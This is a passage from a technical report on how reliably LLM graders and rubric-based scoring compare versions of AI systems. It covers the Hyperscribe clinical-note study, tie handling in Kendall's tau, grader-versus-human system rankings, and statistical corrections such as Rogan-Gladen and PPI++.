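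Whether fewer ties would raise or lower tau depends on the variant of the formula, and Shah and colleagues report neither the variant they used nor the tie rates. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) show that the effect can be large for programs that score machine translations. Under a variant of tau that counts every tie in a program's scores as a mistake, breaking ties at random raised the taus of two programs by around 0.5 to 0.6, even though random choices add no information.

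Tau-b has a different problem in that it is undefined when a rater gives every item in a group the same score, and researchers usually drop such groups from the average. In an English-to-German comparison of two programs, Deutsch and colleagues found that Metric-X beat MaTESe by 0.296 to 0.281 when both were averaged over the same 773 source segments. MaTESe had appeared to win by 0.281 to 0.270 when its average covered those 773 segments and Metric-X's covered 1,133.

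Something similar could have happened with Hyperscribe. As notes improved, more cases probably had a rubric under which all ten notes scored 100%. If the team's software skipped those cases, the two columns of taus come from different sets of cases, and those sets change from version to version.

The newer models' style may matter as well. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and another on not repeating the chart. If the newer models' notes differed from one another mainly in these respects, o3's rubrics and the clinicians' would rank them more similarly. A model update that changed the gap between the two vendors' notes could also shift tau a good deal. Each case had five notes from each vendor, so 25 of the 45 pairs contain one note from each. If two rubrics both put one vendor's notes on top and otherwise agreed only by chance, their expected tau would be 25/45, or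 0.56, which is almost as high as the highest figure in the team's results.

The rise may also be partly noise. Shah and colleagues give no confidence intervals. With 823 cases, random variation in which cases were included should move a median tau by only about 0.01 or 0.02, assuming that tau varies between cases by around 0.3. But clinician-o3 tau ranged from 0.34 to 0.44 over the first four versions, whose median scores were within a point of one another, so it clearly varies for reasons unrelated to the median score. Version 3 had already reached 0.44, more than version 7's 0.42. If the seven clinician-o3 figures were in random order, the last three would average at least as high as they did about 6% of the time (2 of 35 possible groupings). Even that may overstate the evidence for a real rise, since the last three versions all came after the same model update and are not independent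 trials.

### Are o3's rubrics most reliable near the ceiling?

Shah and colleagues suggest that rubrics written by a model are the best substitute for experts' rubrics once scores have bunched together. They add that a team then has the most to gain from inexpensive automatic grading, because small regressions are hard to spot. It is risky for a team to act on this conclusion.

Clinician-o3 agreement caught up with clinician-clinician agreement mostly because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other. If clinician-clinician tau had dropped to zero, a clinician-o3 tau of just 0.05 would have exceeded it. Even at a tau of 0.45, two rankings without ties put more than a quarter of pairs in opposite orders.

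The paper also reports a second measure, the average difference between a note's positions in two rankings. In the last three versions, it was 1.79 to 1.83 places between a clinician and o3, and 1.96 to 2.02 between two clinicians. Two random rankings of ten notes would differ by 3.3 places on average, so both pairs agreed much more than chance would predict, but o3's advantage was only about a fifth of a place. This measure is calculated from the same rankings as tau, so it isn't independent confirmation.

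Tau within a version can't show whether a rubric would detect a regression. Suppose a new prompt makes all ten notes for a case omit the patient's allergies. The order of the notes may not change, and tau would then stay the same whether or not any rubric had a criterion for allergies. A rubric detects the regression only if the average score falls from one version to the next, and the team did not test o3's rubrics separately for that.

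Shah and colleagues acknowledge that two rubrics can rank notes identically while emphasising different clinical matters. They also sensibly recommend that future studies report the spread of scores alongside any agreement figure. Their own spread figures support the compression explanation but can't show that the rubrics improved.

### How to separate the explanations

The team could test several of these possibilities with notes it has already graded. If it ranked the notes from versions 4 and 5 together, each case would have 20 notes with a wider range of quality. If clinician-clinician tau then returned to about 0.5, that would support compression. The team could also look for early cases in which all ten notes already scored highly. If clinician-o3 tau matched clinician-clinician tau in those cases too, compression would be enough to explain the later pattern. To avoid the selection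 problem in the grant study, the team should pick these cases using a rubric that isn't part of the comparison, such as one of the roughly 1,400 accepted clinician rubrics it never used.

Calculating tau separately for each vendor's five notes would show how much of the agreement comes from differences between vendors. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole patients instead of single cases, because most patients contributed several.

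To handle ties, the team could name its variant of tau, use the same cases throughout and report tie rates. Deutsch and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the share of pairs that both raters put in the same order or both score as equal. It is always defined, so no case drops out. Some raters almost never give exactly equal scores, so Deutsch and colleagues also treat differences below a threshold as ties, and choose the threshold that gives the best agreement. The threshold did not carry over well between two Chinese-to-English datasets with tie rates of 23% and 41%, so one fitted to Hyperscribe's early versions might not suit the later ones. The measure can also give a useless rater a misleadingly high score when ties are common. On the English-to-German data, a dummy program that gave every translation the same score reached 0.534, while the best real program reached 0.605.

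None of these checks would show whether models have become better at writing rubrics. To test that, the team would have to keep the notes fixed and change the rubrics. It could have a newer model write a new set, rank version 1's notes with it, and see whether agreement with the clinicians' rubrics rises above the original 0.39. At o3's prices, writing the set would cost very little, and grading one version against it would cost around $500, judging by the team's total grading bill. A second set from o3 would also be useful, because the team doesn't report how closely two o3 rubrics for the same case agree.

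## Do graders put other systems in the same order as people do?

No clinician ranked Hyperscribe's seven versions, so nobody knows whether its grader put them in the right order. For other systems, researchers have had both people and a grader judge the same set, then measured how well the two rankings agree. The best graders nearly match the human order when the systems differ widely in quality, but they do worse when the systems are similar. Some graders get the order badly wrong.

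### Why accuracy on single outputs isn't enough

Random errors largely cancel out over many cases, but errors that favour one system do not. Suppose experts prefer system X's outputs to system Y's in 5,500 of 10,000 cases. A grader that agrees with them in only 65% of cases, but makes its errors at random, should choose X about 5,150 times (65% of 5,500 plus 35% of 4,500), so it will almost certainly put X first.

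A second grader agrees with the experts in 90% of cases, but all 1,000 of its errors favour Y. It therefore chooses X only 4,500 times and ranks Y first, and adding cases would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) point out in *JuStRank* that the usual tests of LLM graders count errors without measuring which systems benefit from them. The second grader would score far higher than the first on those tests.

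### What studies of older metrics found

Researchers first studied this problem with automatic metrics, programs that usually score a translation or summary by comparing it with one written by a person. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that a few outlying systems could make a translation metric seem to agree with people much better than it really did.

In *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues then tested metrics on 4,380 translation systems that Microsoft had evaluated. Paid bilingual raters scored about 500 sentences from each system from 0 to 100. For each pair of systems, the researchers checked whether a metric favoured the one with the higher average human rating. The table shows the results for BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with a reference translation, and COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings. The last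 row follows from the other figures by subtraction.

| Difference in human ratings | Pairs of systems | BLEU correct | COMET correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very clear (*p* below 0.001) | 1,176 | 94.6% | 99.2% |
| Less clear (*p* from 0.001 to 0.05) | 541 | 74.3% | 90.6% |
| Not significant | 1,627 | about 60% | about 70% |

BLEU looks reliable in the first row, but it was wrong about a quarter of the time in the second. The last row is harder to interpret because the order from the human ratings may be wrong.

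Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, tested how well metrics order systems with similar scores. In the recent summarisation papers they surveyed, the average reported improvement was 0.5 points on ROUGE, a metric based on words and phrases shared with a human-written summary. ROUGE's tau with human judgments was 0.45 on one dataset and 0.73 on another over all pairs of systems, but only 0.08 and 0.00 among pairs no more than 0.5 points apart. So for improvements of the size being published, ROUGE's ordering matched people's little more often than chance. BERTScore is a metric that compares meanings instead of exact words, and its tau on the first dataset fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the fifth of pairs with the closest scores.

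These estimates are rough. The first dataset has 16 systems, which make 120 pairs, so the closest fifth contains only 24. People judged only 100 summaries per system, and human rankings based on different random samples of those summaries had a tau of at most about 0.85 with each other. Even a perfect metric would therefore have disagreed with the human ranking on some of the closest pairs.

### LLM graders as rankers of systems

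Gera and colleagues tested 48 graders on 63 chatbots' answers to 500 difficult prompts. Forty of the graders were language models (ten models, each asked for judgments in four ways), and eight were reward models, which developers train to score answers. The human ranking came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The best grader's ranking had a tau of 0.83 with the human ranking, so it ordered about 8% of chatbot pairs differently. How the language models were asked for judgments mattered nearly as much as the choice of model.

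*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test with 18 systems and 12 graders. The strongest graders had rank correlations above 0.9 with Chatbot Arena, but nearly all graders did much worse on systems with similar ratings. In one set-up with GPT-4o as the grader, tau fell by about 0.25 when the researchers kept only pairs within roughly 40 rating points of each other. At a gap of 40 points, users prefer the higher-rated system in about 56% of votes. The researchers had already dropped pairs whose human ratings had overlapping confidence intervals, so uncertainty about the human order is unlikely to explain the fall.

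The researchers also found that the way a team combines scores can determine whether a grader is useful. When Llama 3.1 70B scored answers one at a time on an easier set of prompts, ranking systems by their median score gave a correlation of only 0.18 with the human ranking. Using the mean gave 0.56, and counting which system scored higher on each prompt gave 0.88. Most of this grader's scores were nearly identical, so the median and mean hid small differences that were visible on individual prompts. With GPT-4o, all three methods gave between 0.85 and 0.88. Hyperscribe's published results rely on medians, and a count of which version scored higher on each case would be easy to add.

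*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) is a more recent study that used newer models and had the graders read the same answers that people had voted on. It gave five graders 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems, showing each grader every pair of answers in both orders. The second column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with individual votes after allowing for chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). Voters had a clear preference in 23 pairs of systems, and the last column counts how many of those pairs had a favourite that samples of up to 100 verdicts did not reliably identify.

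| Grader | Kappa with single votes | Tau with voters' ranking | System pairs in the wrong order (of 36) | Pairs still unsettled (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 16 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku often disagreed with individual voters but nearly reproduced their ranking. For 22 of the 23 pairs, 25 verdicts from either grader were enough, while eight pairs needed at least 50 human votes. The other three graders had problems that more verdicts did not fix at the sample sizes tested. Opus, for example, favoured Anthropic's systems more than voters did, ranking Claude Opus 4 fourth when voters ranked it seventh. Bias toward a grader's own maker can't be the whole explanation, because Luna, an OpenAI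 model, favoured Anthropic's systems even more strongly.

The two best graders, Flash-Lite and Haiku, also favored some vendors, rating Google's and OpenAI's systems higher than voters did and Anthropic's lower. This didn't hurt their rankings, because voters also had Google's and OpenAI's systems in the top four places and Anthropic's in the bottom three. The difference may come from noise in individual votes rather than bias, since a grader that judged quality as voters do, but more consistently, would give the stronger systems more wins. Gera and colleagues likewise found that some graders consistently exaggerate the gap between strong and weak systems. But if Flash-Lite and Haiku are biased toward certain vendors, they could do much worse on another set of systems.

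In this study, the graders that agreed better with single votes also ranked systems better. But Gao and colleagues and Gera and colleagues both found that the graders most accurate on individual answers were not always the best at ranking systems. Han and Kim's results are also limited because the voters were members of the public expressing a preference, not experts applying a rubric, and because Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor results.

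In some fields, the agreement is much worse. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a study of marketing ideas, found that graders' rankings of models typically had a correlation of 0.35 or less with those of human panels. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) compared programs that order search results. Some used language models, and others were artificial programs whose results the researchers had made worse by controlled amounts. Human judgments ranked a selected group of the artificial programs above every program that used a language model, while LLM graders ranked that whole group below every such program.

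### Clinical and rubric-based evidence

Medical studies more often compare verdicts on individual texts than rankings of systems. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviews 134 studies and reports that graders often had moderate to strong agreement with experts in the studies that checked. But common measures in this literature, such as kappa and correlation across outputs, don't show whether the graders' errors favour one system.

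In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) compared six openly available LLM graders with clinical experts on German hospital documents. In one test, experts and graders chose between a discharge summary written by a person and one written by a language model. For their main analysis, the researchers used gpt-oss-120b, one of the graders that agreed most closely with the experts.

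| Preferred summary | Experts | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 84.6% | 66.3% |
| Written by a model | 7.4% | 33.7% |
| Tie | 8.0% | 0% |

Replacing the experts with the grader changed the outcome of 41.7% of comparisons, with a wide confidence interval of 27% to 58%. The grader still ranked the human-written summaries above the model-written ones, as the experts did, because the experts' preference was so strong. The human-written summaries led by 77 percentage points with the experts and by 33 with the grader. If the experts had preferred them by only 40 points, the same 44-point shift would have put the model-written summaries first.

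All six graders leaned towards model-written text. This may be less of a problem when a team compares two versions of one product, since a model writes both sets of outputs. Pakull and colleagues suggest that a biased grader "may still rank model versions consistently" if the evaluation stays fixed, but they didn't test this. The suggestion is plausible if the bias affects every version equally. For example, gpt-oss-120b overrated the succinctness of report summaries by an average of 1.31 points on a five-point scale. Adding 1.31 points to both versions' scores would leave the difference between them unchanged, unless the scale's maximum capped either score.

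*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes an older experiment by Brake and Schaaf that is closer to a comparison of versions. Two note-writing systems used the same kind of language model, but one wrote the whole note at once and the other wrote each section separately. The systems scored nearly the same on standard automatic metrics. But five reviewers, three of them medical experts, read 40 notes and found far fewer contradictions about age, gender and body parts in the notes written all at once.

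Brake and Schaaf then asked an LLM grader specifically about these contradictions. Its agreement with the reviewers (kappa) was 1.00 for gender, 0.79 for age and 0.32 for body parts. A grader asked a precise question can therefore detect some faults that a general score misses, if someone already knows what to ask.

Rankings can also differ between graders when experts write the rubrics. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) evaluated three AI research assistants on 65 questions, using 931 criteria written by experienced AI researchers. Both graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, put Google's assistant first, OpenAI's second and Grok's third. Google's lead over OpenAI was statistically significant under Sonnet (0.692 to 0.620) but could have been chance under Flash (0.810 to 0.771). The benchmark's creators had earlier used Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the grader and found OpenAI narrowly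 ahead, by 0.703 to 0.693. All three graders put Grok last, but a company choosing between the top two would have got a different answer depending on the grader, and there was no human ranking to check against.

### Successive releases and live users

The most useful evidence for a product team would come from successive releases of one product. Researchers could compare the grader's scores with blinded expert preferences, or with the results of an A/B test, in which a company randomly gives some users the old version and others the new one.

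Part of Kocmi and colleagues' study comes close to testing this, although its graders were translation metrics. Over three years and 333 rounds of evaluation, Microsoft's raters compared the company's latest translation system, its best one from the previous year and a competitor's. The raters found a significant difference between Microsoft's old and new systems in 161 cases, and BLEU scored the better system higher in 99.4% of them, a higher rate than any of the other 11 metrics. For Microsoft's new systems and the competitors', BLEU scores agreed with the raters in only 90.7% of 246 cases, while COMET scores agreed in 98.4%.

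BLEU's near-perfect record is misleading because Microsoft's developers used BLEU to decide which new systems the raters would see. A system that translated better but scored lower on BLEU never reached the raters, so BLEU's worst mistakes are missing from the data. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that relying on BLEU led the company to reject systems that people would have preferred, but they admit that this evidence is indirect, because nobody rated the rejected systems. The pairs that raters did see may also have been easy for any metric, since 11 of the 12 metrics were right at least 95% of the time. The researchers worked at Microsoft and were studying its products, but their conclusion does not favor the company.

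A team can make the same mistake if it releases only the versions its grader scores highly and then asks users about them. The grader will appear to agree closely with users, because users never see the good versions the grader rejected. Sending a few rejected versions to experts would give a fairer estimate of agreement.

Kocmi and colleagues used paid raters, and the studies by Gera, Gao, and Han and Kim used Chatbot Arena votes. None of these studies compared scores with how a product's users behaved after an update. An A/B test would add evidence that raters can't supply, such as how much clinicians edit the notes they receive.

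### From different vendors to adjacent versions

A high tau across many vendors' systems is weak evidence that a grader can separate systems close in quality. If the 63 systems in *JuStRank* fell into seven tiers of nine, a grader that always put the tiers in the right order but guessed within each tier would be guessing on 252 of the 1,953 pairs. Its expected tau would be (1,953 − 252)/1,953, or 0.87. That is higher than the tau of any of the 48 real graders, but the grader would not help in choosing between two systems in the same tier.

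*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons on which graders are most inconsistent often matter least for recovering the overall human ranking. This is a good argument for using LLM graders to build a leaderboard, where putting a few adjacent systems in the wrong order does little harm. It doesn't help a team deciding whether to replace version 3 with version 4, because that decision depends on one comparison between two systems of similar quality.

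Adjacent versions are easier to compare in one respect, because they often use the same underlying model and write in a similar style. A grader's preference for a vendor or style should therefore affect both about equally, so a grader that ranks vendors poorly may still rank versions well. For example, Opus misplaced Anthropic's systems in Han and Kim's study, but it might still compare two versions well if both run on the same Anthropic model.

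That advantage disappears when a new version changes the model. For example, the grader's preference for the newer models' writing could have contributed to Hyperscribe's jump at version 5. Specific criteria, such as whether a note gives the dose of a drug, leave less room for such preferences than a general request to pick the better answer, but none of these studies measured how much less.

A team that wants to rely on published agreement figures should look for figures calculated on pairs of systems close in quality, like those from Gao and colleagues and from Deutsch, Dror and Roth, and preferably on versions of a single product. Microsoft's 161 pairs do compare versions of a single product, but the versions were a year's work apart and had already passed a filter based on one of the metrics being tested.

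## How much of a real difference survives the grader's errors?

Consecutive versions of a product often differ in true quality by only a few points, and a grader's mistakes can shrink, hide or reverse a difference that small. For a grader that gives yes/no verdicts, simple arithmetic shows how much of the difference remains.

Two rates describe such a grader. The true-pass rate is the share of truly good outputs that it passes, and the true-fail rate is the share of truly bad outputs that it fails. (Statisticians call them sensitivity and specificity.) The team sees this pass rate:

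observed pass rate = (true rate × true-pass rate) + (1 − true rate) × (1 − true-fail rate)

The first part counts the good outputs that the grader passes, and the second counts the bad ones that it passes by mistake. Suppose the true-pass rate is 0.9 and the true-fail rate is 0.7, and a new version raises the share of good outputs from 70% to 80%:

old version: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72%

new version: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%

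If a grader has the same error rates on both versions of a system, the observed gap between them is the true gap times Youden's J, which is the true-pass rate plus the true-fail rate minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. Here J is 0.6, so a true 10-point improvement shows up as 6 points.

A medical benchmark allows a rough estimate of J for a real grader with expert-written rubrics. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 and two groups of physicians apply yes/no criteria to 11 models' answers, making 82,500 decisions each. The physicians judged 51.0% and 54.3% of the criteria met, but GPT-5.1 only 36.9%. These figures and the published agreement scores imply a true-pass rate of 0.60 to 0.65, a true-fail rate of about 0.9, and a J between 0.5 and 0.6. Taken at face value, that J means little more than half of a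 real difference would show up in the score. Some of the apparent error may be the physicians', however, because the two groups agreed with each other only about as well as GPT-5.1 agreed with them.

### How a better version can score lower

The measured difference is certain to point in the right direction only if the grader's error rates are the same for both versions. Suppose the grader passes only 80% of the new version's good outputs, perhaps because they use an unfamiliar format. The new version then scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70%, which is below the old version's 72%, although it is actually 10 points better.

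In general,

observed gap = (J × true gap) + (new true rate × change in true-pass rate) − (1 − new true rate) × change in true-fail rate

where J is the grader's value on the old version. In the example, a fall in the true-pass rate from 0.9 to 0.825 is enough to cancel the whole improvement. The true-fail rate matters less because only a fifth of the new version's outputs are bad. It would have to rise from 0.7 to 1.0 to have the same effect. So for a system that is already fairly good, the main danger to a fair comparison is a change in how often the grader rejects good work.

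### The cost in cases

Even a constant error rate increases the number of cases an evaluation needs. By convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. A team with a perfect grader would need about 290 cases per version to detect the rise from 70% to 80%. With the grader in the example, the measured rise is only from 72% to 78%, and detecting it takes about 810 cases per version, or 2.8 times as many. The required number grows roughly as 1/J², so a team whose grader has a J of 0.3 would need about 11 times as many cases as a team with a perfect one.

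The same calculation gives the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true difference that an evaluation would reliably find:

minimum detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) / J

*p* is the observed pass rate and *n* is the number of cases per version. The 2.8 comes from the 80% and 5% conventions and matches the ratio above only by coincidence. The table assumes a pass rate of about 75%.

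| Cases per version | J = 1 | J = 0.8 | J = 0.6 | J = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12 points | 15 points | 20 points | 30 points |
| 800 | 6 points | 8 points | 10 points | 15 points |
| 3,200 | 3 points | 4 points | 5 points | 8 points |

A team with 800 cases and a J of 0.6 would therefore often miss an improvement of 5 points.

Teams can do better by running both versions on the same cases and analysing the differences case by case, as Fiedler (2026) recommends in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Suppose the new version fixes 10 outputs in every 100 and breaks none. A perfect grader would give both versions the same grade on the other 90, and a test of about 70 cases would be enough to detect the improvement.

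A noisy grader removes much of this advantage. If the example grader made unrelated errors on every output, it would often give different verdicts on two equally good outputs, and the team would need about 590 cases, more than eight times as many as with a perfect grader. If it always gave the same verdict to two equally good outputs on the same case, its errors would mostly cancel and the team would need about 140. Real graders presumably fall somewhere in between. A team can see where its own grader falls by checking how much the paired differences vary.

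### Weighted rubrics

A rubric score combines many verdicts, and each criterion has its own J. If Δᵢ is the real change in how often outputs satisfy criterion *i*, and the error rates stay constant, then

observed change = (Σ *w*ᵢJᵢΔᵢ) / (Σ *w*ᵢ)

If each case has its own rubric, *i* can stand for a type of criterion, such as criteria about drug doses. A criterion that the grader judges inaccurately counts for less than the expert intended, so the grader in effect changes the expert's weights.

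This makes a reversal possible even when no error rate changes. Suppose two criteria have equal weight. The grader has a J of 0.9 on whether the note gives the dose and a J of 0.2 on whether the treatment plan is sound. A new version improves by 10 points on doses and gets worse by 20 points on plans. The true score falls by 5 points, but the observed score rises by (0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 20)/2 = 2.5 points. The clinicians who wrote Hyperscribe's rubrics found treatment plans hard to turn into criteria, so plans may have counted for less in its scores than the weights suggest. Error rates by criterion would show whether this happened, but Shah and colleagues don't report them.

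Using several criteria reduces the number of cases a team needs, because each case provides several verdicts. The size of the reduction depends on whether the grader's errors on different criteria are independent. Whether or not they are, a low J still increases the number of cases needed.

### Correcting the score

If a team knows its grader's error rates, it can reverse the arithmetic. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

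estimated true rate = (observed pass rate + true-fail rate − 1) / J

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to LLM graders. They estimate the two error rates from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both people and the grader have labelled. In the example, 72% becomes (0.72 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 70%, and 78% becomes 80%.

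Errors in those estimates add uncertainty to the result. For a single version, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / J²

where θ is the true rate, *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the true-pass and true-fail rates, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of good and bad outputs in the calibration set. Grading more outputs reduces only the first term. Once the team has graded plenty, the number of human labels determines the precision.

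Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide. But the observed pass rate in the example is 30%, which at their grader's accuracy rates (also 0.9 and 0.7) means that none of the outputs is truly good. When 70% are good, their formula requires about 540 labels for an interval that narrow. Without a grader, experts could reach the same precision by labeling a random sample of about 320 outputs.

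Lee and colleagues work out the condition under which the corrected grader is the better choice. If its two rates are equal, both must be above about 0.85, and the true rate must not be too close to 0% or 100%. None of the seven graders they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark.

In tests with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the correction reduced the bias in all six chatbots' win rates, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, so they would be of little use for telling two similar versions apart.

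The correction also works for graders that choose among more than two marks. In a simulation with 1,000 items and six grades, the grader favoured the middle of the scale and put 312 items in a grade where only 250 belonged. The correction reduced that count to 265. It needs enough human labels in every grade, because the team must estimate how often the grader confuses each grade with every other grade.

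Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, starts from the human labels and uses the grader to refine them. In the refined version, called PPI++,

estimated true rate = human pass rate on labelled outputs + λ × (grader's pass rate on all outputs − grader's pass rate on labelled outputs)

Suppose experts pass 76% of a labelled sample, while the grader passes 80% of that sample but only 78% of all the outputs. The sample was probably a little easier than average, so the estimate should be lower than 76%. With λ at 0.6, it is 76 − 0.6 × 2 = 74.8%. The method chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the grader is useless, λ goes to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

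PPI++ needs fresh labels for every version because it assumes that the labelled outputs are a fair sample of the ones under test. The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't need this assumption. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when the share of good outputs differs between the calibration set and the test set, provided the grader's error rates are the same on both. If they are, a team could pay for 540 labels once and reuse them for every later version, which would soon cost less than having experts judge 320 outputs each time.

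### When two versions share a correction

Fiedler's paper is mainly a warning against this kind of reuse. If both versions use the same error rates, most of the formula cancels and the corrected difference is just

(new observed rate − old observed rate) / J

The correction can therefore make a difference larger but never change its direction. In the earlier reversal, the better version scored 70% and the old one 72%. A shared correction with a J of 0.6 widens that 2-point deficit to 3.3 points, even though the true change is a 10-point improvement.

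Fiedler tested the problem in simulations with a true gap of 5 points between two models. In one set, J was 0.3 for the weaker model and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the stronger one. When J was 0.3 for both, the expected gap in the raw scores was only about 1.5 points. When J was 0.6 for the stronger model, the shared correction had more bias than the raw scores, and its confidence intervals contained the true gap less often. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, remained fairly stable, but the test favoured it because the simulated data matched its assumptions.

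A study with real data gave worse results. Fiedler compared two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The graders read each model's reasoning without its final answer. For the shared correction, Fiedler estimated the error rates from Qwen's answers alone, as a team would if it had labels for its current model but not the challenger. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader.

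| Subject | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers | True lead | Raw scores | Shared correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Law | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |

In biology, Gemma was actually ahead of Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49.3 to −19.4. With a second grader, Gemma 4 31B, the corrected difference was −21.8 points, also with an interval well below zero. The correction reversed the order because Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's.

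In law, the difference between the raw scores was almost exactly right, but only because Mistral Large happened to overrate both models by similar amounts. Correcting each model's score with the grader's error rates on that model's answers avoided the false confidence in biology, but the interval, −63.5 to +52.8 points, was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right in biology but overstated the lead. Because the grader's J was near zero on Gemma's answers, PPI++ relied almost entirely on the labelled third of the questions, and Gemma had probably done unusually well on those.

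Graders may be more accurate than the study found. Fiedler asked them whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, then checked their verdicts against whether the final answer was correct. If a model guessed correctly after poor reasoning, a grader that rejected the reasoning would be marked wrong. The two models come from different companies, so the comparison is closer to Hyperscribe's change of models at version 5 than to a change of prompts.

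Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and distrusting a shared correction if the two values differ. This check is useful, but it can miss a grader that is stricter with the new version. Suppose 80% of outputs are truly good in both versions, but the grader's true-pass rate falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and its true-fail rate rises from 0.7 to 0.8. J is 0.6 both times, yet the observed score falls from 78% to 68%. Something similar affected the mathematics results. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but Mistral Large's true-pass rate was clearly lower for Gemma, at 0.887 against 0.947. Fiedler's checklist also asks teams to report the two rates, which are more informative than J for comparing versions.

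A partial remedy is to estimate the grader's error rates separately for groups of outputs, such as short and long ones. Lee and colleagues suggest this as future work, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an estimator that lets the grader's quality vary between groups. Separate estimates should help if the new version only writes more long answers, but they won't help if the grader's error rates on long answers differ between the old and new versions.

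### Do error rates stay constant as systems improve?

We can expect a grader to reject more good answers as systems get better, because better systems are more often right where the grader is wrong. Imagine 100 yes/no questions, of which the grader can answer 80. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the 80 right and 15 more. The grader marks both models against its own answers. It marks A's 5 extra correct answers wrong and A's 15 mistakes right, because A made the same mistakes as the grader, so A scores 95. B scores only 85 by the same method. The grader's true-pass rate, the share of correct answers it passes, is 80/85 (0.94) for A and 80/95 (0.84) for B.

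Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this kind of grading completely reverses the ranking of any set of models that are right wherever the grader is right. Real models get some questions wrong that the grader gets right. When Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the MMLU exam questions, supplied the answer key for ten leading models, it put them badly out of order but did not fully reverse their ranking.

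Rubrics should reduce this problem, because the expert tells the grader what to look for. Checking whether a note gives a dose doesn't require knowledge of the right dose. But many criteria still depend on the grader's own knowledge. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to judge answers by their medical accuracy and to require consistency with current medical knowledge. If a new version of the system is more accurate than the grader, the grader could mark its correct answers as wrong.

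Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested whether graders stay accurate as the systems they grade improve. They trained three small models as graders on answers from older, weaker models, then tested them on answers from newer, stronger models to the same questions. In each test, the grader saw one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, in both orders, and had to choose the correct one both times. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

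The graders were less accurate on the newer models' answers in every setting. On competition mathematics questions that the graders hadn't seen in training, their accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the grader and the training method. On MMLU-Pro, it fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Retraining the graders on the newer answers raised their accuracy on those answers by up to 7.6 points.

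Most product teams prompt a general-purpose model instead of training a grader, so the results for the same three models before training may be more relevant to them. These untrained models were also less accurate on the newer answers than on the older ones, by 2.7 to 4.7 points in mathematics, so out-of-date training can't explain the whole drop. Newer answers aren't always harder to judge either, since graders trained on them usually did better on them than on the older answers. The untrained models were weak graders even on the older answers, with 31% to 41% accuracy, and a leading model might lose less accuracy on the newer ones.

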